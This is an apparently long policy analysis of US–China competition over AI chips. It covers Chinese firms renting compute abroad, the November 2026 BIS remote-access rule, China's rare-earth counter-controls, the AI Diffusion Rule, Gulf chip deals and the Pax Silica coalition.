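The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. It repeated this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So when BIS restricted AI accelerators in October 2022, it controlled where the chips went but not who used them afterwards. A company in Shanghai could not import an H100, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy one and let the Shanghai company use it.

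For the first year, Chinese companies could even own such chips if they kept them in a country the rule did not cover. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. Chinese companies that wanted to use the best chips abroad then had to use ones that someone else owned.

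The restriction on ownership later became uncertain by accident. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system. Exporters asked whether the older restriction still applied. BIS answered a year later that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published at the end of May 2026. The guidance let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped in the meantime.

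### Who rents, and where

Some of the customers are small. Reuters found in 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account, bought through an intermediary, to use A100s and H100s.

Larger customers often rent whole groups of servers. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. An American server company had sold them to the Indonesian telecoms operator Indosat for about $100 million, and Indosat's customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The newspaper also described four Chinese engineers whose employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. They flew there with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet would have taken months.

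ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly planned to spend $6.8 billion on computing power outside China in 2025. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported plans for ByteDance to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, owned by the company Aolani Cloud. Those chips would have about as much computing power as Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger.

Much of this business is close to Singapore. The city's government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and electricity, and did not resume until 2022. Developers built instead in the nearby Malaysian state of Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam. The region has good undersea cables and is near enough to China for engineers to fly in. Megaspeed's rental contracts, described earlier, were also for chips in Southeast Asia.

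Nobody publishes a total for the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, but the earlier estimates imply one. If the smuggled chips Epoch AI estimates make up about a third of the computing power inside China, the country has about 2 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies would then be renting the other 800,000 or so of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates, though both estimates are so rough that the true number could be far from this. If 800,000 is right, Chinese companies rent almost as much computing power abroad as Huawei will produce in 2026.

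Chinese developers rarely disclose where they train their models. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, whose Qwen and Doubao models are among China's best, were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. It said more of this work had moved abroad after the United States blocked the H20 chip that April. DeepSeek was an exception, training in China on chips it had stockpiled. Chinese law also keeps some work in China by barring companies from sending certain personal data abroad to adapt models for Chinese customers.

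### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting computing power, but most customers could have kept renting it. The proposal did not cover foreign companies that rented out their own servers, such as Indosat. The Biden administration left office a year later without adopting it.

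A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require licences for using a controlled item over a network, as it already can for shipping one. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in September 2024 but not the Senate. Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, reintroduced the bill in 2025. Tang quotes his argument that cloud access gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted in November.

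The US government had meanwhile taken a smaller step when it opened sales of the H200 to China in January 2026. The rule in the Federal Register required licence applicants to list any remote users located in China or seven other places, or with parent companies there. The recipient of the chips also had to screen its customers. But these conditions applied only to chips sold under the new licences, so they did not cover servers already running in Johor.

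### The rule of November 2026

In mid-November, during the Megaspeed scandal, BIS announced a much broader rule, which it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

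BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some early reports wrongly said it took effect at once. Because it is an interim final rule, it binds companies before the public has commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

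The main part concerns data centres anywhere in the world. Anyone who exports advanced accelerators, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that all of the following are true:

1. The chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power to a company from a listed place. The list consists of Macau and more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.
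2. The company has its headquarters there, or its ultimate parent does. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese.
3. The amount of computing power is "significant", which the rule defines as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS has used for single chips since 2023.

An H100's total processing performance is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

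12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

DeepSeek needed about two months to train V3 on its 2,048 H800s. With only 758 of them, the same training would have taken about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research or a modest service without the provider needing a licence, but not enough to train a leading model of 2026.

| Group of chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
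|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 cluster, in China | 2,048 | 2.7 |
| INF Tech's rented servers in Jakarta | about 5,800 | about 8 |
| ByteDance's planned servers in Malaysia | 80,000–90,000 | more than 100 |

The rule counts data centres together if they share work and data over a network, so dividing chips among several buildings does not by itself keep an operator below the limit. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the servers that Chinese customers use from the rest.

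"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns or controls them. This revives part of the 2024 proposal on customer identity and extends it to foreign companies that rent out computing power. A licence can also be required long after the original sale. For example, a Malaysian data centre that buys chips to serve local banks needs a licence if it later uses them for a large Chinese customer.

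BIS kept its 2009 opinion that providing computing power is not an export, but made the sale of a chip depend on what the buyer will do with it, which its existing powers allow. This gives it less control over chips already in foreign data centres. Operators that were providing significant computing power to Chinese customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator that needs Nvidia's next chips has more to lose from this than one that is content to run its present servers until they wear out. BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals, and Morrison Foerster consider these claims open to challenge.

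Stan notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok needs many accelerators to choose videos. But the same chips can often train a language model, and the data centre's owner may struggle to tell which job a customer is running.

### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk that buyers there will divert chips "higher than normal". At the same time, BIS formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored earlier licence requirements for a longer list of countries.

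Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has published no country-by-country evidence for the five. The smuggling investigations suggest why Malaysia and Singapore were included. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. Brazil belongs to WAICO, but nothing in the rule connects its inclusion to that membership. Joining the American coalition, Pax Silica, did not protect Singapore, which was one of its first members.

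Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore get chips for a data centre in Johor more easily than a Malaysian or Japanese company can. An unpublished draft from July 2025, which covered only Malaysia and Thailand, would have let companies from the United States and "a few dozen friendly nations" ship chips without a licence for a few months, according to TechNode Global.

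The exclusion favours computing providers that the US government can supervise directly. It also favours American cloud companies over their competitors, and gives a government that wanted its own data centres a reason to look for chips elsewhere. A later section describes how the five governments have responded. Stan adds that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements, or have its companies blacklisted.

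### Did renting preserve American leverage?

One argument for allowing the rentals is that a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas an accelerator sold to a buyer in Beijing will work for years even if relations with Washington collapse. Renting also kept Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick had hoped chip sales would, and deprived Huawei of those developers' money and feedback.

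But the owner of a foreign data centre cannot take back a model trained there, because the model is a file that the customer can copy. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. A Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia, copy it and run it on Ascend chips at home. Cutting off the company afterwards may stop it from training another model, but it can still use the one it copied. The controls were meant to deny Chinese companies the ability to train advanced models, which the November rule explicitly targets.

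Dependence also gives a government leverage only if that government can withhold something. Before November 2026 no rental needed a licence, so the United States had no licence to refuse, and there is no public sign that China gave up anything in return for access. China may even have gained bargaining power, because it could more easily reject the H200 when the companies that most needed Nvidia's chips could train abroad.

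For these reasons, the rentals seem to have served the United States poorly before the rule. But they left Chinese companies vulnerable to being cut off, and the rule lets the US government exploit this. If the estimate of 800,000 H100-equivalents is even roughly right, Chinese companies would need at least a year to replace what they rent, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. The rented computing power may be the most that the United States can take away from them quickly. Doing so would also hurt the United States, because companies that lost their servers would have strong reasons to support Huawei and avoid relying on American chips again.

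### What to watch after November

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, and companies already renting out computing power had until February to apply for licences. BIS has not said how it will measure success, according to Bureaucracy Times. The licensing decisions will be the first useful evidence of the rule's aim. If the Commerce Department refuses nearly all the applications, it will have chosen to deny China the computing power. If it approves many of them with conditions, such as limits on training, it will be using access to bargain.

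Trade talks could provide more direct evidence of leverage. Tang reports that President Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. A Chinese offer on minerals or tariffs in return for rental licences would show that Beijing valued the access enough to make a concession. If Beijing instead ordered the work brought home, that would suggest it preferred to lose the access and speed up substitution.

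The rule should affect prices before it affects new models, because a model released in early 2027 may have finished training before the rule took effect. If Chinese companies have lost computing power that they cannot replace, the mark-up on smuggled servers and the cost of renting an Nvidia chip inside China should both rise. Steady prices would be harder to interpret, because they could mean that Huawei had filled the gap or that data centres in Johor had kept their Chinese customers.

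## From 2023: China's counter-controls on minerals and technology

An excluded state can retaliate by withholding something the club needs, whereas substitution helps it manage without the club. It can then offer to resume supplies in return for restored access, or use the disruption to deter further exclusion by showing what another restriction would lead to.

China is well placed to retaliate with minerals. By its own count, it was the top producer of 17 critical minerals in 2025 (ETO, *Chinese AI undercuts American models*, 2026).

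### From gallium to rare earths

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its controls on lithography machines, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Gallium is used in power and radio chips, and germanium in optical fibre. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. Most of China's later controls came within days of an American measure.

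| Date | Chinese control | American measure shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | licences for graphite | wider chip controls |
| December 2024 | near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| February 2025 | licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | new tariffs |
| April 2025 | licences for seven rare earths | much higher tariffs |
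| October 2025 | five more rare earths, and goods made abroad | the "50 per cent rule" on subsidiaries |

The December 2024 notice also banned exports of all dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to American military users, according to the law firm Pillsbury. American buyers partly evaded the ban on minerals. Reuters found that US imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had surged. Nvidia's chips were reaching China through Malaysia in a similar way.

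The April 2025 controls did far more damage. They covered dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, and applied to every destination. In May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan.

### Why processing is the chokepoint

China mines about 60 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 per cent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). For years American and Australian mines sent much of their ore or concentrate to Asia for processing, so opening another mine does not by itself end dependence on China.

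Refining is hard because rare earths are chemically so similar. A plant dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an organic liquid that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. It then repeats the step many times. Suppose each stage improves the ratio between two elements by a factor of 1.5, and the plant wants both to come out 99.9 per cent pure, or 999 parts to 1. The theoretical minimum is:

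stages = ln(999 × 999) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 34

A working plant needs more than this because it has to draw off its products continuously and repeat the process for other pairs of elements. Plants normally use hundreds of tanks in sequence. Operators also have to dispose of radioactive thorium from the ore. Chinese engineers have decades of experience with this work. In December 2023, the Chinese government added magnet-making methods to the processing technologies it bans companies from exporting.

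The Australian company Iluka won government backing for a refinery in 2022 and planned to open it in 2027, even though it had already stockpiled the ore. A new mine often takes more than a decade to develop. Dysprosium and terbium are especially scarce outside China, and Lynas, another Australian company, began separating them commercially, in Malaysia, only in 2025.

### The rules of October 2025

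On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities. China announced its broadest controls ten days later. The trade scholar Cui sets out this sequence in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. According to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, MOFCOM said it was controlling dual-use goods in line with common international practice. Chinese officials had probably prepared at least some of the six detailed notices before the American rule appeared, but the timing and some of the wording suggest a response to it.

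*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* for the first time applied Chinese export law to goods made in other countries. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, coating materials for chipmaking, and parts containing those magnets if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value. For a $5,000 motor in a chipmaking machine, $5 worth of Chinese dysprosium would have been enough. The usual American threshold for foreign-made goods is 25 per cent. The notice also covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology for processing rare earths or making magnets, an approach similar to the American foreign direct product rule.

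Two provisions closely resembled American rules. MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for organisations on its control lists and for subsidiaries in which they held 50 per cent or more. It would also decide case by case on supplies for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment to produce them. Supplies for research on AI with potential military uses would get the same case-by-case review. South Korea had not written the American rules, but the Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* predicted that China's would affect the main products of South Korean chipmakers.

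The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December. President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, and the two governments reached a truce before either measure took effect.

### The truce

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. MOFCOM presented the main terms as matching suspensions:

| The United States | China |
|---|---|
| suspended the 50 per cent rule for a year | suspended the controls of 9 October for a year |
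| suspended port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping for a year | suspended its countermeasures for a year |
| cut its fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points and kept a further 24 points of tariffs suspended | adjusted its retaliatory tariffs |

China also suspended its near-total ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) adds that China would buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year, restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl and end investigations of American chip companies.

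The White House announced general licences for rare earths and other minerals that would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", but Pillsbury found no mention of the licences in China's announcements after the summit. According to Global Rift, the April 2025 licensing system was still operating in December 2026. The suspension did not cover the ban on supplies to the American military or the February 2025 controls.

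Retaliation continued after the truce. In the summer of 2026 American regulators restricted more Chinese communications equipment and robots, and the Department of Homeland Security barred imports from 43 Chinese companies over forced labour in Xinjiang. On 5 August China tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, put seven American companies on a sanctions list and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) quotes the complaint by China's commerce ministry that Washington had violated the leaders' agreement.

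On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. It later suspended the mineral ban until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). These short extensions let China still threaten to reimpose the restrictions while the two governments negotiate a longer deal.

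### What retaliation bought

China's controls of 2023 and 2024 brought no visible relief from the American chip rules, which kept getting tighter. The United States began making concessions only after the rare-earth shortage of 2025, and several of those concessions have other possible explanations.

| American concession | When the US had imposed the restriction | Evidence of a link to minerals | Other explanations |
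|---|---|---|---|
| resumed sales of chip-design software, July 2025 | May 2025 | followed talks about rare-earth supplies | Washington may have imposed it only to trade it away |
| allowed H20 sales, July 2025 | April 2025 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick tied it to a deal on magnets | Nvidia's lobbying; fear of helping Huawei |
| suspended the 50 per cent rule, November 2025 | September 2025 | MOFCOM paired it with the October controls | the cost to companies of tracing their customers' owners |
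| cut the fentanyl tariff, November 2025 | early 2025 | came from the same summit | China's promises on chemicals |
| offered the H200, late 2025 | 2022–23 | no public exchange | Nvidia's lobbying; the 25 per cent charge |

The suspension of the 50 per cent rule is China's clearest success. Washington gave up an enforcement tool, since a listed company can again buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and both governments described the suspension as part of the deal. But China obtained it by suspending controls of its own that were newer than the American rule. The newsletter Sinocism credited China with "escalation dominance in rare earths", meaning that it could escalate further than its opponent could tolerate, but also described the United States as having strong leverage that it had been unwilling to use.

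All but one of the restrictions in the table dated from 2025, so retaliation mostly returned China to its position of a few months earlier. The exception was the restriction on H200 chips, most of which China rejected. The White House's list of American concessions does not include the lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory that China needs to make better accelerators.

Deterrence is harder to judge because nobody can list the rules Washington decided not to issue. Trump suggested that Lutnick had held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, which is some evidence that the threat worked. It may have delayed some American measures, but it did not stop the US government from restricting the rental of computing power in November 2026, a week after China extended its suspension. That restriction had strong political support after a spy scandal.

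### The search for other suppliers

The April 2025 rules required companies in Europe, Japan and India to obtain licences, even though their governments had not set the American tariffs. The October rules would have covered more of their trade with one another. Dependence on China had become a risk even for countries outside the dispute.

Trump signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the Asia trip that produced the truce. The US Defense Department had already agreed in July 2025 to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and to guarantee it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee protects the company from the kind of price fall that hurt new mines after the 2010 rare-earth episode. MP Materials planned to open a large new magnet factory in 2028.

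Some of this began before 2025. Washington had funded rare-earth projects for years, and Japan had spent more than a decade reducing China's share of its supply from about 90 to 60 per cent. But the shortage led governments to pay for plants that could not compete with Chinese prices. Chinese retaliation thus gave Western refiners customers and money they would otherwise have lacked, as American chip controls did for Huawei. Few of the new plants will produce much before the late 2020s, so for several years China can still threaten to restrict exports, though each new plant will weaken that threat.

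### Draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government functions or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also covers design methods for AI chips with stacked or closely packed dies. Companies can export restricted technologies with a licence.

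Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers since the day it was proposed. By 22 October, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

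The draft is probably not retaliation. American companies lead in models, so withholding Chinese ones would hurt the United States much less than withholding dysprosium. MOFCOM says the revision is routine, aimed at no particular country and partly meant to prevent misuse such as autonomous hacking, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But the catalogue has served as a bargaining tool before. In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to it while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, which gave Beijing a say in any deal.

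The draft matters more to states that already rely on Chinese AI. Health ministries that want to run the next Chinese model on their own servers, often to avoid depending on the developer, might have to wait for a Chinese licence. The draft changes nothing for ministries that have already downloaded a model or use one through the developer's servers.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review the most capable ones and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. They also see strong reasons for China to keep releasing models, since open weights help offset its shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers something to optimise for. China would also lose customers if it made licences hard to get. But a government that turned to Chinese models to escape American conditions can no longer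 assume that the best ones will stay available without Chinese conditions. Even before the draft appeared, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advised companies that depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider.

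## 2025 and 2026: states that deal with both sides

Most governments would like to buy American chips, trade with China and use whichever AI models suit them. Until 2025 few had to think of this as hedging, because neither country asked much about their dealings with the other. The United States then tried a worldwide quota on chips, separate deals with rich buyers, a coalition that states could join and, in November 2026, licences for particular countries.

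### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying chips with few limits. Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, remained cut off. The other 150 or so countries formed a middle tier, with quotas on the chips they could buy.

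Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027 combined. An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the cap in H100s was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000

By spring 2025 the American developer xAI had about four times as many Nvidia chips at a single site in Memphis. But small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies that passed American security checks could exceed it.

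| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit, in H100s |
|---|---|
| A company placing small orders | about 1,700 a year, outside the cap |
| All other unapproved buyers together | about 50,000 through 2027 |
| The same buyers, if their government aligned its export controls with Washington's | about 100,000 through 2027 |
| An approved company from any country not under embargo | about 320,000 through 2027 |
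| An approved company from a close ally | 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power |

Approved American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Most of the large data centres in a middle-tier country would therefore probably have belonged to foreign firms, especially American cloud providers. A government that wanted its own companies to buy more could sign an agreement with Washington, which was in effect offering another 50,000 H100s in return for a say in the country's export policy.

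The middle tier included several governments that thought of themselves as allies, among them Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members. Poland, one of the 17, spends a larger share of its economy on defence than any other NATO member. On the day the rule was published, two European commissioners objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule was also hard to reconcile with European law, which lets goods move freely inside the single market, so a German buyer can normally resell a server in Warsaw.

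American companies also objected. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle tier would doubt they could get enough American chips and would turn to Chinese suppliers. Seven Republican senators made a similar argument in April. The threat of switching was weak at the time, because no Chinese company could have sold any of these countries 50,000 good accelerators. The objections probably mattered because Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft wanted the sales.

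When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, BIS said it would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Those countries gave up nothing in return. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law, which made the main alternative to American chips riskier to buy.

A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend accelerators for a national AI project. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited the plan as proof that China was already exporting its technology. The minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day.

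### The Gulf bargain

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023. They had money, cheap electricity and room to build, and they bought technology from China and the United States. The UAE's leading AI company, G42, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so American intelligence agencies cared who its suppliers were.

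G42 gave up these ties before it got many chips. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". By February 2024 it had sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under a security agreement that both governments supported. But Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund, reportedly took over the management of G42's China investments, so the UAE may have kept some of the ties that G42 gave up.

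The UAE got its reward in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. If these were all B300s, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, one year's imports would have the computing power of 1.25 million H100s, 25 times what the AI Diffusion Rule allowed ordinary buyers in the country over three years.

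Saudi Arabia announced a new state-owned AI company, Humain, during the same trip. Nvidia agreed to sell it 18,000 GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. The first order alone would have used up nine-tenths of the old national cap.

Licences came more slowly than announcements. The first approvals, in the autumn of 2025, went to American companies. Microsoft disclosed that it had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 7,600 B300s, to the UAE. On 19 November the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions.

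| Buyer | Announced in May 2025 | Approved by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American companies in the UAE | about 400,000 chips a year | Microsoft: about 7,600, plus approvals for others |
| G42 | about 100,000 chips a year | up to 35,000 |
| Humain | 18,000, then several hundred thousand over five years | up to 35,000 |

An approval for 35,000 chips was still large. Those chips have about as much computing power as 88,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger.

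Saudi Arabia got the same allocation as G42 after giving up less. Humain reportedly promised not to buy from Huawei. But Huawei had opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and the state oil company, Aramco, was running DeepSeek's models in its own data centre. The Saudi crown prince also offered money, raising his planned investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion on the visit to Washington that coincided with the chip approval. The UAE had promised $1.4 trillion over ten years.

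This is the clearest case so far of a club obtaining concessions for access to chips. The Gulf states valued the chips so highly, and the Chinese alternative was so poor, that G42 removed equipment it had already paid for. But the United States also had its own reasons to agree, because American cloud companies were short of electricity at home and were to receive most of the promised chips. Once G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, it could no longer credibly threaten to stay with China while it waited for American licences.

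### What Pax Silica members promise and get

The Gulf deals were bilateral, but in December 2025 the State Department tried to bring its partners together in Pax Silica. Seven countries signed the declaration in Washington on 12 December. The Netherlands and the UAE took part without signing, and Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development attended as guests. In *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, Ang (2025) described the founders as Washington's most trusted partners in AI.

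NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the declaration. The members agree to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", a phrase that avoids naming China. They also agree to work together against dumping and subsidised overcapacity, and they "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks", including data centres and fibre-optic cables. If enforced, this last promise would be the most expensive one for a country whose phone network runs on Huawei equipment.

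In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration specifies no number of chips, no deadline and no penalty, so a member that could not get a licence would have nothing in it to appeal to.

Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced more practical benefits at a summit in June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists PaxPass, an application to speed up shipments of critical goods, backed by $50 million in American funding, and help for members that send AI products through Panama. The United States would also set up an economic security zone in Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government, and a training school with Stanford University. These benefits are useful but small compared with the 35,000 chips that G42 and Humain each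 received through bilateral talks.

The summit also produced a statement on AI opportunity, whose signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Washington was using the summit to influence how other countries regulate American AI companies as well as where they buy minerals.

Qatar became the coalition's eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, as MeriTalk reported, and the UAE followed within days. India joined in February, and Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway joined during the spring. Ten more countries signed in the week of the June summit. By November the coalition had 27 signatories, counting the EU.

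The membership differs greatly from the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. Only ten of the 18 close allies in that tier have signed, and France, Canada, Spain and Taiwan are among those that have not. Fifteen signatories come from the old middle tier, including Israel, Singapore, India and all the Latin American members. American officials now seem to care less about a country's record as an ally than about what it can add to the supply chain. This gives countries outside the traditional alliances more bargaining power, but their position can change with American needs.

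The Philippines shows what a useful country can gain, and what it may risk, by joining Pax Silica. It has large nickel deposits and a long military alliance with the United States. The government joined in April 2026 and agreed to set aside 4,000 acres north of Manila for an industrial zone for AI supply chains. Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks an ordinary bilateral deal could not have provided this zone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* adds that such projects could alter the region's security arrangements.

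The zone caused a dispute almost immediately, showing that a concession that seems minor in a negotiation can be politically difficult for a government to carry out. The head of the Philippine agency that owns the land said in May that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups feared losing their land. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the zone when coalition members met in San Francisco in November.

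### India, the Netherlands and the European Union

The United States left India out when it launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Indian opposition politicians blamed their government. The two countries were in a trade dispute, and the United States was charging tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil. In early February 2026 Trump cut the rate to 18 per cent and said India had agreed to stop buying the oil. The two governments also promised to increase trade in AI accelerators. India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February, ten weeks after the launch.

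Exclusion from the coalition probably had little to do with India's trade concessions, because the tariffs were costing it far more. The coalition also had reasons to want India. Simanjuntak mentions its chip designers, its capacity to process critical minerals, and its political weight as a member of the Quad, alongside the United States, Japan and Australia. India could offer all of these and still depend on American chips as much as before.

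Membership in the coalition did not guarantee reliable access to American AI. When Washington temporarily cut off foreign access to two American models in June, India asked for assurances that it would not happen again, according to Simanjuntak. India stayed in the coalition and signed the next declaration in November.

The Dutch company ASML makes the only chipmaking machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the coalition can hardly do without. Yet the Netherlands attended the launch without signing and joined only in June 2026, on the same day as Germany, Greece and the EU, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). Dutch officials and companies worried that membership would bring pressure to further limit ASML's sales to China. Waiting did the Netherlands little harm, since Washington could not replace ASML with another supplier. But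 the declaration did not resolve the existing dispute over those sales.

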